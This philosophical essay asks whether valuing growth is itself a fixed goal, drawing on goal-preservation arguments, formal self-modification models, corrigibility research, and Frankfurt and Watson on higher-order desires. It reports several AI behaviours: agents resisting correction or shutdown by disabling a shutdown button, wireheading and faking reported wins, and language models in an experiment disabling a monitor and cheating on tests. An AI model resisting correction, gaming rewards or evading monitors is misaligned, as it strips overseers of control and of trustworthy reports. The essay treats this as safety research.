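# Whether Valuing Growth Is Itself a Fixed Goal

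## The claim that growth is one more fixed goal

Some agents care about improving their own values. A person may want, for its own sake, to become fairer or less impressed by money. This seems unlike a fixed goal, since she expects her goals to change and welcomes the change. One objection is that she has a fixed goal like everyone else, which is to improve, and that she will keep this goal while her others change. Whether the objection is right depends on whether an agent could hold all its values open to revision, including the value of revising them. Philosophers have approached this problem by studying the human will, and AI researchers have approached it by asking what a machine able to rewrite its own goals would do with them.

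Here, an agent is any person or machine that acts in pursuit of goals. Its *final goals* (or final values) are the things it pursues or cares about for their own sake. A parent's final goals usually include their children's welfare, but not catching a particular train. A *growth value* is a final value that calls for improving one's own values, as when someone values becoming morally better. A *standard of improvement* is whatever an agent uses to tell whether a change in its values is for the better or for the worse. It may be a principle the agent could write down, a trusted friend's judgement, or a sense of having finally seen something properly.

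Trying to change what one wants does not always express a growth value. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes wanting to enjoy exercise in order to exercise more and be healthier. Someone who manages this changes what she likes, but for the sake of health, which she already valued.

Ruth grew up thinking that she owes nothing to people outside her own country, but she is no longer sure. She has been wrong about moral questions before, and she expects that some of her present views are wrong too, though she cannot tell which. She wants to correct them because she wants her moral views to be right, whatever that turns out to involve, and not for the sake of peace of mind or a good reputation.

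### Why an agent would keep its goals

The argument for goal preservation (an agent's tendency to prevent changes to its own final goals) starts from the premise that an agent compares the futures its options would lead to and ranks them by the goals it has when it chooses. If the agent replaced one final goal with another, it would work toward the new goal, and the old one would usually fare worse because the agent would no longer pursue it. Since the agent evaluates the replacement by the old goal, the replacement is usually a bad choice by its own standards, and an agent that recognizes this will try to prevent it.

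Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used this reasoning to argue that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that picks up the goal of burning books, perhaps suggested by a malicious arsonist. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this tendency "goal-content integrity", and defended the idea again in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom applies it only to final goals, because an agent that learns of a better route to its ends will readily drop its subgoals.

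Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, denying that instrumental rationality, the rationality of fitting means to ends, requires an agent to keep its goals at all. Formal models give the argument some support. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality produces a bias towards preserving one's desires even when those desires are picked at random. The word "usually" is still needed in the argument, because a bias doesn't hold in every case and some goals are better served by being changed.

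*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig 2020), which argues against what it calls "the finality argument", gives two versions of that argument. The first is the argument from consequences just given. The second concludes that a rational agent will never change its final goal, rather than that it usually won't. On this version, changing the final goal is an action like any other, so a higher-ranking goal would have to warrant it, and by definition no goal ranks higher than the final goal.

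This second formulation is neater, but it uses "final" to mean ranked above all other goals, rather than pursued for its own sake. Ruth cares about both her children and having the right moral views for their own sake, and it may well be that neither concern always outranks the other. If so, she has two final goals in the sense defined above but no highest goal, and that definition allows her to revise one in light of the other. The second formulation reaches its conclusion only for agents whose goals form a single ranking with one goal at the top. Totschnig notes that the argument's proponents do think of rational agents in roughly this way, as ultimately seeking to realise one well-defined goal.

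People seem to be counterexamples to the thesis. Someone who gave decades to a political cause may leave it and devote herself to her family. According to Totschnig, proponents reply that human motivation is a muddle left by evolution and social influence, so a person who changes her life in this way never had a truly final goal. Totschnig grants that this is probably true in some cases. But applied to every case, the reply makes the thesis hard to test, because any goal that an agent gives up is then counted as not having been final. The same problem arises when the argument is extended to growth.

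### From goal preservation to the relocation claim

Bostrom's list of exceptions includes what looks like a growth value. An agent might have a final goal about the content of its goals, such as becoming the type of agent that is motivated by compassion. Such an agent would change its final goals on purpose. Bostrom finds something similar in people who decide to have a child. They may foresee that they will come to value the child for its own sake, and they may want a child partly because they want to become someone who cares in that way.

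These cases are exceptions to the rule that agents keep their final goals, but they barely weaken the reasoning behind it. The agent that makes itself compassionate is acting on one of its existing goals, and it would presumably resist being made cruel for the same reason. The *relocation claim* generalises the point: an agent with a growth value still preserves a fixed goal, only at a higher level. The claim also applies to Ruth, with the important difference that she, unlike Bostrom's agent, cannot name the value she wants to end up with. If she could, she would probably adopt it today.

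The claim is easy to assert in one breath, and it is more persuasive that way than it should be. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. To value growth is to prefer some changes in one's values to others.
2. That preference needs a standard, something that marks the preferred changes as better.
3. The same standard judges all the changes the agent considers.
4. Changes to the standard are among these, so the agent judges them by the standard itself.
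5. The agent resists whatever comes out worse by its standard, and so resists losing the standard.

The first step is hard to deny. Ruth welcomes only some changes to her values. A head injury that left her indifferent to cruelty would change her moral views, and she would go to some trouble to avoid it. She has a preference about which values to have, close to the desires about desires that Harry Frankfurt made central to the theory of the will and that Gary Watson thought could not explain as much as Frankfurt claimed. It also seems that something about the changes she prefers must make her prefer them. She would rather revise her view of foreigners after a year of working alongside refugees than after swallowing a pill, and this is no accident, even if she would struggle to explain it.

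The next two steps need more argument. Someone might argue for a single standard as follows. Suppose Ruth used one standard for her views about strangers and another for her views about honesty. She would need a way to decide which one applied and what to do when they conflicted, and that would be her real standard. As for changes to the standard, suppose Ruth thinks a moral view is better if it holds up after a fair hearing from the people it affects. A friend points out that infants and animals cannot speak at a hearing, and Ruth agrees and amends her standard. A defender of the relocation claim will say that she must have had a reason, that the reason came from something she kept throughout, and that this was her standard all along. On this view, her standard was presumably the aim of getting morality right, and the "fair hearing" was only her best guess at how to do that.

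Ruth would turn down a drug that made her permanently content with her current moral views, by the same reasoning that leads the book lover to refuse. She now believes a life without correction is worse, so she protects her wish for correction much as other people protect their comforts.

The relocation claim doesn't require human values to be rigid in the everyday sense. Ammann's *Premise one* defends the view that realistic models of human values treat them as malleable. Someone who accepts the relocation claim can agree that nearly all human values are malleable, as long as the value placed on growth is fixed.

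Callard gives a good short statement of the relocation claim in *Can We Change Values?*, a December 2025 episode of Minds Almost Meeting. Hanson had proposed that people should doubt their values much as they doubt their beliefs, because they picked up most of what is in their heads quickly and carelessly, from parents or films. Callard replied that to doubt your values because they might be wrong "presupposes that you value them being right". People can test one value against another. Callard loves buying dresses and also wants space in the bedroom, and can ask whether one gets in the way of the other. But noticing the conflict does not show which should give way. A higher value may decide that, and "that's the one precisely that you're not questioning". Callard still thinks people can change their deepest values, by coming to care more fully about something they so far care about only dimly.

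### A weak and a strong reading

Hanson accepted Callard's point but denied that it undermines his view. Anyone who questions a belief relies on other beliefs, and nobody infers from this that some beliefs are beyond question. Likewise, a person may have to hold some values constant while she evaluates others, and cannot change them all at once. Callard objected to the parallel because some philosophers, including Descartes, have thought that one could doubt all one's beliefs at once and arrive at something certain, whereas nobody has attempted the equivalent for desires. That may be so, but it is an objection to doubting all one's values at once, which Hanson had already conceded a person cannot do.

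The exchange depends on an ambiguity in the relocation claim. On the *weak reading*, whenever an agent revises a value, it relies on some value or other that it does not question during that revision. On the *strong reading*, the same value guides every revision the agent would accept and is never itself open to revision.

The strong reading does not follow from the weak one. A ship can have someone on watch every night without any one crew member staying awake every night, because the crew can take turns. Similarly, different values might guide Ruth's changes at different times. At thirty, she gives up her view of foreigners because it offends her sense of fairness. At forty-five, after nursing her father, she comes to think that her idea of fairness relied too much on equal shares, and she corrects it out of compassion. Later still, she finds that compassion has been leading her to tell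 people comfortable lies, and she restrains it for the sake of honesty. A value guided each change, and the first two of these values were themselves later corrected. This shows that the inference fails, but not that every value a person has could be corrected in this way. The wish to get things right is an obvious candidate for one that could not.

The weak reading is easy to accept. Without any guide, a change in someone's values would be like the effect of a blow to the head, something that happened to her without her judgment. The first two of the five steps establish little more than this. The strong reading also needs the steps about the single standard, in a demanding form. "The same standard judges all changes" could mean that Ruth applies one standard to all the options before her on any given occasion, or that she applies one standard throughout her life. The argument about settling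 disagreements between standards supports at best the first meaning, and only the second makes anything permanent. Callard's phrase has the same gap, because the value one is "not questioning" now may be the one under question next year.

Whether the strong or the weak reading is true affects how far ahead a machine's values can be predicted. Totschnig observes that belief in unchanging final goals inspires both a fear and a hope about artificial intelligence. The fear is that a machine will make paper clips until nothing else is left, as in Bostrom's scenario, and the hope is that a machine will serve humanity forever. Both depend on the goals being permanent. If the strong reading holds for a machine that values growth, its makers could in principle find the one standard it will never give up and predict something about it in the long run. If only the weak reading holds, knowing its present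 standard tells them which change it would accept next, but after many such changes it might have values that it would have resisted at the start.

After years of examining her conscience, Ruth might begin to think that the habit has made her cold, and that her sister, who never thinks about such things, is the better woman. On the strong reading, if Ruth's wish to improve is fixed, she can cut back on self-examination only as a better way of improving herself. On the weak reading, she might come to think that her preoccupation with improving herself was one of her mistakes, and stop caring about improving.

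## Why an agent would protect its goals, and when it would not

The last of the five steps is that an agent resists any change that is worse by its standard, so it resists losing the standard itself. Computer scientists have proved something close to this for idealised machines, which gives this step better formal support than the others. But the proof depends on assumptions about how the machine evaluates its future, and one of them excludes growth values.

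### Three ways to evaluate a future self

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument for goal preservation and looked for situations where it fails. In their model, an agent acts and its environment returns an observation, and this cycle repeats forever. The agent has beliefs about what it will observe and a utility function that rates each stage of its history between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later stages count for less. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far.

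Unusually, each action in the model has two parts. One part affects the world, as a chess move does. The other selects the utility function that the agent will have at the next step, and an agent that wants no change selects the one it already has. The agent can make any modification at any moment, without penalty. No real machine has that much control over itself, but the exaggeration is deliberate, because an agent that would leave its goals alone even with this much control would have fewer chances to change them if it had less.

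What the agent does with this power depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\right]$$

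$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\right]$$

All three agents calculate the expected sum of discounted utility from the present step *t* onwards. The history up to step *k*, written $h_k$, contains the agent's actions in the world and its observations, but not its modifications. The formulas differ in the subscripts on *u* and on the expectation. The subscript on *u* shows whether the agent rates step *k* with the utility function it has now ($u_t$) or the one it will have after acting at that step ($u_{k+1}$). The subscript on the expectation shows how the agent predicts its own behaviour, where "ig" means it assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself, and "re" means it takes into account that a modified agent will act differently.

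Suppose the agent plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it enter a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If γ is 0.9 and honest play would earn an average of 0.6 per step, honest play is worth 6 in total. The hedonistic agent rates the future by the utility function it will have then, so the command is worth 1 per step, or 10 in total, the highest value possible. It therefore enters the command and stops caring about chess. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its easy rewards, and might be hard to stop.

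The ignorant agent rates the future by its present function, but it doesn't foresee that the command will change how it plays. It is therefore indifferent between a good move with the command attached and the same move without it, and may wreck its own goals by accident.

The realistic agent foresees that it would play badly if it were satisfied with any position. Lost games are bad by its current utility function, so it leaves the command alone. (It might still make the chess program report false wins, since that doesn't change the utility function.) The main theorem generalises this. If the agent's first policy is the best one by the realistic formula, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the *original* utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to compute faster, as long as the rewrite doesn't make its actions worse by that function.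 The theorem covers only the situations that the agent's own behaviour leads to.

Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent of this sort has *some* optimal policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, which may still damage themselves. Their own theorem rules out harmful modifications under every optimal policy. An agent of this general kind can still be very willing to change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which they use as an example, may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

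Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, because that function appears at every step of the formula. The theorem shows what follows if an agent evaluates its whole future by its present goals, but it doesn't show that every rational agent must do so. The hedonistic agent calculates correctly, but it is a poor model of someone like Ruth. It welcomes a change of goals, but what it wants most is to become satisfied with everything, which is roughly what the drug of permanent contentment would do to her. Ruth's openness, whatever else it involves, includes caring now about what she will be like later.

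### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that utility functions don't depend on modifications. An agent may rate a game of chess, or the number of people it has helped, but not the fact that it has changed its own goals. Everitt and colleagues had a good reason for this restriction. Building a penalty for modification into an agent's goal could stop it from modifying itself, and they wanted to show that designers don't need one. But the restriction also rules out a reward for modification. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Bostrom's agent that wants to become compassionate, or to Ruth, because both have goals about their own goals.

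In the model, an agent can also combine any action with any modification, including none. In life, an action often brings a modification with it. Someone who takes a demanding job to pay for her parents' care may foresee that the job will make them matter less to her. If no other job pays enough, taking it may still be the best way to help them, judged by what she wants now.

Gallow gives a cleaner case about an imagined AI called Sia, whose only goal is to push the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pushing the left button makes her want only to push the right one, and pushing the right button makes her want only to push the left one. If Sia protects her goal, she can never act on it. She achieves it best by letting it change, because after pushing the left button she will want to push the right one, and doing that restores her original goal.

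Such cases are exceptions, and a simple decision shows why Gallow found a bias towards preservation. Suppose Sia will later choose between two outcomes, X and Y. If she changes her desires now, she will certainly choose Y, and if she keeps them, she will choose whichever she prefers today. She may also care about the change itself, so she has three outcomes to compare: X with her old desires, Y with her old desires, and Y with new ones. If her desires are random and each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three, because two of the three outcomes involve keeping them. In the remaining third of cases, she most wants the outcome in which her desires have changed, and valuing growth is one reason she might. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions but doesn't estimate how many, because there is no natural way to say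 how likely an agent is to face one decision rather than another.

Some agents would stop their own improvement. Suppose designers give a machine a utility function that changes whenever people correct it, hoping it will come to share their values. If the machine predicts its future realistically and judges it by its current utility function, it will usually expect a correction to make things worse, since the correction will lead it to pursue something else. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. (A machine whose unchanging goal is to do whatever people turn out to want has no such motive, since learning what a goal implies is different from changing it.) An agent's values can therefore have been improving up to now even though the agent has no growth value and doesn't want the improvement to continue.

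The theorem also assumes an agent that optimises perfectly and knows what each modification will do to it. An agent with limited abilities can misjudge a rewrite and accept one that slightly changes its goals. It will then evaluate the next rewrite by the altered goals, so it will have no reason of its own to undo the mistake. Suppose each rewrite reduces what the agent would achieve, measured by its original goal, by 1 per cent, which is too little for it to notice. After a hundred rewrites it would achieve only about 37 per cent of the original amount, even though at every stage it would have resisted any change it recognised as harmful. An agent that preserves its goals protects the ones it has at the time, and after many small errors these may be far from the ones it started with.

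### A growth value in numbers

The realistic way of evaluating the future can be extended to an agent that values growth. In a simple example, the agent exists for ten periods. Its utility function assigns 1 to each period in which it pursues some goal A, and a growth term adds a one-time bonus *g* if it revises its values after reflection at the midpoint. The agent knows that this revision will lead it to stop pursuing A. It predicts its own behaviour correctly and rates the whole future by its current utility function, without discounting.

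| Choice | Periods spent on A | Bonus | Total if *g* = 6 | Total if *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the revision | 10 | none | 10 | 10 |
| Accept the revision | 5 | *g* | 11 | 9 |
| Delete the growth term beforehand | 10 | none | 10 | 10 |

When *g* is 6, the agent accepts the revision because 11 is more than 10. From the sixth period on, it does things to which its original function assigns zero, even though it could have continued with A. The theorem rules out this behavior for goals that ignore modification.

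Suppose that in the third period someone offers to delete the growth term, so that the agent would care only about A. The agent can foresee that it would then compare 10 periods of A with 5, refuse the revision and finish with 10. That is worse than 11 by the function it has when it receives the offer, so it turns the offer down. The agent is willing to give up A but not the value that makes giving up A worthwhile, which is the pattern the relocation claim describes.

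When *g* is 4, the agent refuses the revision, since 9 is less than 10. It values growth for its own sake but chooses not to grow, because it would lose more from giving up A than it would gain from growth. If the revision came after seven periods, the same agent would accept it, because it would then get 7 plus 4, or 11. The agent accepts when *g* is larger than the number of periods of A that it gives up. The agent with the smaller bonus also has no reason to protect its growth term, because it will refuse the midpoint revision with or without the term.

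Even the agent with the larger bonus would let its growth term be deleted in exchange for enough A. If someone offered it two extra periods of A to accept the deletion, it would end up with 12 instead of 11, so it would agree. Once it has collected the bonus, its original function gives it no further reason to keep the term, and whether the revised agent still values growth depends on what the revision happened to leave in place.

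A more lasting growth value would also reward later revisions. Suppose the agent earns 6 for a revision after the fifth period and another 6 for a revision after the eighth, and either one ends its pursuit of A. If the first revision would remove the growth term, no second revision would follow, and accepting it would bring 5 plus 6, or 11. The agent would do better to refuse, pursue A for all eight periods and then revise, which brings 8 plus 6, or 14. If the first revision would leave the growth term in place, accepting it would bring 5 plus 6 plus 6, or 17, so the agent would give up A but still protect the value that rewards further change.

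The relocation claim holds for agents of this kind, but only because it is built into the example. The example applies one utility function to every option, including the option of changing that function, and the claim is that agents with growth values do this in general. The arithmetic cannot show that Ruth does. To fit the model, she would need something like a fixed rate of exchange between improving and everything else she cares about. Her values would also have to settle in advance which changes count as "reflective", and whether she could revise such a rule by applying it to itself is a further problem. If she has neither the rate nor the rule, this kind of calculation can't predict which changes she would resist.

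### Whether letting a goal go is irrational

A defender of the fifth step might say that instrumental rationality requires an agent to evaluate the future by its present goals. An agent that lets itself stop wanting something seems to neglect a means of getting it.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues against the claim that almost any intelligent agent would preserve its goals. The argument depends on the distinction between means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. It addresses only means-rationality because the claim it disputes relies only on that.

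Owen, for example, intends to finish restoring a boat by September. He knows that if he spends June abroad, he will lose interest in the boat. He goes, loses interest, and hasn't finished the boat by September. By then he no longer wants to finish it, so he isn't failing to take the means to any of his ends. While he still wanted to finish it, the deadline hadn't passed, so he hadn't yet failed. On this argument, Owen never has the goal and fails at it at the same time, so he breaks no rule of means-rationality. The three philosophers still accept that keeping a goal usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it.

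The obvious reply is that Owen went wrong when he decided to go, because he still intended to finish the boat and chose something he knew would prevent it. If he had sold his only tools that day, while still intending to finish, we would call that irrational without waiting until September. Means-rationality concerns whether he takes the steps his end requires, and he can neglect them long before he fails.

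*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* anticipates this reply. It accepts that an agent is normally irrational to ensure now that it will later lack the means to its goal, but makes an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Owen sells his tools, he will later want to finish the boat and be unable to, whereas if he lets his interest fade, he will no longer want to finish it.

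There is a difference, but it may not be enough. The reply is about Owen on the day he decides, when he still wants the boat finished, so it doesn't depend on whether he is disappointed later. If he sold the tools and then died in July, he would never be disappointed, but the sale would still have been irrational. The defence needs to explain why, while an agent still has a goal, keeping it should be treated differently from other necessary means.

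Philosophers who take a "wide-scope" view of instrumental reason might supply one. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* describes the view as requiring an agent either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. An agent can comply by taking the means or by dropping the end. Owen complies if he decides on the spot that he no longer cares about the boat and then books his trip, but if he books it while still intending to finish the boat, he doesn't comply until his interest has gone. The timing argument is therefore more convincing for an agent that gives up a goal outright than for one that knowingly allows a goal to lapse.

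Looking for the moment of failure might also be a mistake. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that a person can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it. Someone who means to write a book but puts it off each day may have a decent excuse every day and still have wasted ten years. Andreou and Tenenbaum have ordinary long-term projects in mind, but if they are right about those, the absence of an irrational moment doesn't show that Owen's summer as a whole was rational.

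A similar difficulty appears if an agent counts successes and failures only while it has the goal. Someone whose goal is never to break a promise, and who counts this way, gets a perfect score of zero by ceasing to care about broken promises. But the agent in the numerical example wants as much of A as possible. If it gave up A halfway and counted only the periods before that, it would have 5 instead of 10, so it would still prefer to keep the goal. Whether dropping a goal looks harmless depends partly on whether the goal is to avoid failures or to accumulate successes.

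Even if the timing argument succeeds, it would show only that an agent can give up a goal without being irrational about means and ends, not that any agent will. An agent that chooses by a single goal would usually have no reason to give it up. The realistic agents in Everitt and colleagues' model keep their goals because of how they evaluate the future, and they would do so even if no rule of rationality required it. The fifth step would then need the premise that the agent wants the future to go well by its present values. Ruth largely wants this. She doesn't want to become cruel, and she wouldn't be comforted to hear that the later Ruth won't mind.

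But she also gives up final goals for reasons, which is a matter of ends-rationality. If compassion leads her to stop valuing strict equality for its own sake, she hasn't failed to take the means to any goal she still has. The timing argument doesn't cover that kind of change, because it is an objection to a claim about means alone.

### Goals built to accept change

AI developers have reason to want agents that don't protect their goals, because an agent that protects a wrongly specified goal will resist correction. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it has no incentive to avoid changes that people make through approved channels, such as a shutdown command or a new round of training. It is hard to write a goal that makes an agent corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to reach a target on a grid. On the way it crosses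 a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. By default the agent goes straight to the target and ignores any request. If its designers forbid it to ignore requests, it first detours to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back over the tile to trigger a request.

Earlier researchers tried to remove the incentive in other ways. Koen Holtman proposed adding a term to the utility function that cancels the expected effect of a goal change. Elliott Thornley proposed agents that compare only futures of the same length, so that they would not sacrifice anything to avoid being shut down early. Hudson objects that Holtman's method has problems once the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself, and that Thornley's can make the agent perform worse.

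Hudson's own method turns almost any goal into a corrigible one. First, the designers let the agent refuse any update at no cost, which removes the point of detours. Then they reward each action by how well it would serve the original goal *if the agent refused updates*, and they give this reward whether or not it actually refuses. They add a small bonus δ for accepting. Finally, they make the agent care only about the reward for its present action, which it receives as soon as it has chosen. In symbols, the new reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

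$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

where *i* is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them, and $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the long-run value of the action under the original goal, calculated as though the agent refused.

Suppose that under the original goal, going straight and refusing is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and going straight while accepting is worth 6, because the agent may never arrive. The original agent goes straight and refuses. With δ set to 0.1, going straight and accepting is now worth 10.1, going straight and refusing is worth 10, and the detour is worth at most 9.1. The agent therefore goes straight and shuts down if asked.

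The method also had a large effect on language models that received the transformed goal only as an instruction. Hudson gave three models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time on average. When Hudson told them to pursue the transformed goal instead, the figure fell to 1 per cent, though they still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases. The experiment does not show how firmly a model would hold such a goal if it were trained to have it.

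Hudson's proof that the transformed goals are corrigible covers only what the paper calls "basic" goals, meaning goals that place no value on which goals the agent has. This excludes growth values, much as the restriction in the model of Everitt and colleagues does. The transformed agent is still a problem for the fifth step, because it chooses by a standard that it doesn't resist losing. Suppose an approved message would replace its entire goal, bonus included, with one that refuses all further updates. The agent earns δ for accepting this message, as it would for any other, and it ignores the loss of later bonuses because it cares only about the present action.

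Until such a message arrives, the agent keeps ranking actions by their value under its original goal and treating approved channels differently from all others. In one of the grid experiments, Hudson wanted the agent to accept shutdown through an approved channel but disable a second, unapproved one, and the agent usually did both. Hudson also describes an extended version that penalises the agent for creating other agents that would refuse updates. That penalty gives the agent a reason to make its successors open to change as well, so it protects something beyond its own present choice.

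This agent has no standard of improvement. It would receive the same bonus for accepting a message that made it crueller as for one that made it kinder, so the people who control the channel have to know the difference. Hudson warns that they could use this power for narrow private interests. An agent can leave all its goals open to replacement in this way if it lets someone else judge the replacements. Ruth could do the same by promising to adopt whatever moral views her sister recommends, but she would then rely on her sister's standard, and she would want some reason to think it better than her own.

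## Frankfurt's desires about desires and Watson's objection

According to the relocation claim, an agent that values growth has a fixed goal at a higher level than its other goals. This suggests that the higher level governs the lower ones, though it is not obvious why it should. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, gave the idea of levels its best-known form. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replied that a desire does not gain authority over other desires by being about them.

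### Wanting to want

Frankfurt begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do one thing or another. Animals have these too. People can also have second-order desires, such as wanting a desire they lack or wanting to be rid of one they have. A person can have a first-order desire without acting on it, because another desire is stronger. Frankfurt therefore uses "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, or would do so if the occasion arose.

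Suppose a doctor who treats addicts thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to desire the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't. His second-order desire doesn't change his will. Another man, by contrast, wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. He wants that desire to be his will, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Frankfurt holds that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person.

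Frankfurt calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". He includes all nonhuman animals, very young children, and perhaps some adults. A wanton may be clever and patient, and may think hard about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

Two drug addicts illustrate the difference. They have the same physical condition, and both always eventually give in to their desire for the drug, though each may also have some desire to refrain. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it with everything he can think of, and wants to act on his desire to refrain. The wanton addict feels the same two desires but has no preference about which one he acts on, even though the other will go unsatisfied.

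Frankfurt uses the hierarchy to explain which of a person's desires are really his own. Both of the unwilling addict's desires are literally his. Yet he can intelligibly say that the craving is a force other than himself and that it moves him against his will. Frankfurt explains that by forming a second-order volition, the addict identifies with one desire and withdraws from the other. Identification makes a desire the agent's own, and here it consists in wanting that desire to be the one that moves him to act. The wanton addict has no such higher-order desire, so he neither wins nor loses, whichever of his conflicting desires prevails.

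None of this has to do with improvement. Frankfurt describes a third addict who is delighted with his addiction and would take steps to strengthen his craving if it began to fade. His second-order volition protects a first-order desire from change, much as Omohundro's book lover protects its love of books. Frankfurt also says that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought or any particular basis. Such a volition is an evaluation only in the sense that it is a preference.

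A growth value is more demanding because it calls for changing one's values for the better, so Ruth needs some way to tell better from worse. The second step of the relocation claim was that a preference among changes needs a standard. On Frankfurt's account, a preference about one's own desires doesn't need one, so an argument for that step has to rely on what is special about wanting to improve.

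Ruth also differs from Frankfurt's addicts in that she wants values she doesn't have yet. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to work must already have that desire, and his second-order volition only picks it out from his other desires. In a footnote, Frankfurt considers a person who admires someone so much that he wants to have the same will as that person, whatever it may be. Such an admirer may not yet have the desire he hopes to act on. Ruth would be in this position if she resolved to adopt her sister's moral views without knowing what they were. She is in much the same position when she wants the right views but can't say which those are. Frankfurt sets such cases aside as non-standard, so his account would have to be extended somewhat to cover her. Still, a defender of growth could borrow its main idea and say that Ruth's wish to improve determines which of her other values she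 really endorses.

### One more contender

Watson agrees that some desires are more truly a person's own than others, and that a theory of free action has to explain how. But he objects that orders of desire don't explain it.

The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the second of these desires to win. Frankfurt takes this third desire to settle where the addict stands. But Watson points out that it is a desire like the other two, so adding it only increases the number of competing desires. Something more would have to be true of the third desire for it to count as the addict's own view.

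The worry is clearer when the higher-order desire is the less attractive one. Ben has kind impulses, but after several years among people who admire toughness, he wants to be rid of them. If the higher-order desire is always the person's own, the wish for toughness is the real Ben, and his kindness is something that happens to him, like a craving. This might be true of some people. But it could just as well be that the kindness is Ben's own and he picked up the wish for toughness from his friends. We can't tell which is true just from knowing that one desire is about the other.

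The second part of the objection is that an agent can be a wanton about its second-order desires. Ben might want his kindness to move him and also want his toughness to move him, and not care which of these two wishes prevails. He would then be a wanton about his second-order desires, just as the wanton addict is about his first-order ones. A third-order desire would help only if he cared about it, and the same is true at every higher level. In *Free Will*, an anthology that reprints both essays, Watson (1982) says that the notion of second-order motivation "merely elevates wantonness to higher motivational levels". Frankfurt wanted to use higher-order desires to explain identification, but according to Watson, a higher-order desire has authority only if the agent already identifies with it.

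Frankfurt anticipated some of this in his 1971 essay. He grants that the series of higher desires has no theoretical limit, and that common sense or "a saving fatigue" may be all that keeps a person from extending it forever. He also recognizes that second-order desires can conflict. If the conflict is severe enough, the person may be unable to act, or may act while feeling like a bystander.

But Frankfurt thinks the series of higher-order desires can end without being cut off arbitrarily. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want this, he can properly reply that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment is decisive and "resounds" through all the higher orders, not because he is indifferent to the question, as a wanton would be. Frankfurt thinks it matters little whether we say that the commitment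 implies an endless series of further desires confirming it, or that it makes all questions about further desires pointless.

Watson finds this answer either lame or self-defeating. The question was what gives a second-order volition its special relation to the self. If "decisive commitment" just means that the man will allow no further questions, stopping at this level is arbitrary, because he could have refused them one level up or down. If it means more than that, the commitment explains the special relation, and a commitment is not a desire of any order. A man can commit himself to finishing his work without first wanting to have the desire to finish it. The second order would then be unnecessary, or at least secondary.

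I would not want to lose what is right in Frankfurt's description.

A man who stops asking because he has no doubts is different from one who stops because he is tired. But the willing addict and the fanatic have no doubts either, so Frankfurt still has to connect the absence of doubt with authority. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) reports that Frankfurt later admitted that "decisive commitment" was obscure, denied that it was arbitrary, and tried to explain it through decisions and then through satisfaction.

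### Authority and regress

Two problems are easily confused here. The regress problem is that each level of desire seems to need support from another level. The authority problem is that nothing explains why support from a higher level should count for anything. Peeters credits Watson with the first, while *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000) credits Watson and the philosopher Irving Thalberg with the second. Both attributions are understandable, since Watson raises the two problems within a page of each other.

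Suppose the rule is that a desire is the agent's own only if a higher-order desire *that is itself the agent's own* endorses it. The second-order desire then needs endorsement from a third-order desire, the third-order desire from a fourth-order one, and so on, so no desire ever qualifies. Dropping the italicized words stops the regress, because the second-order desire no longer needs endorsement. But the shorter rule doesn't explain why that desire's endorsement should make anything the agent's own. It would be no more arbitrary to say that a second-order desire is the agent's own only if a strong first-order desire agrees with it.

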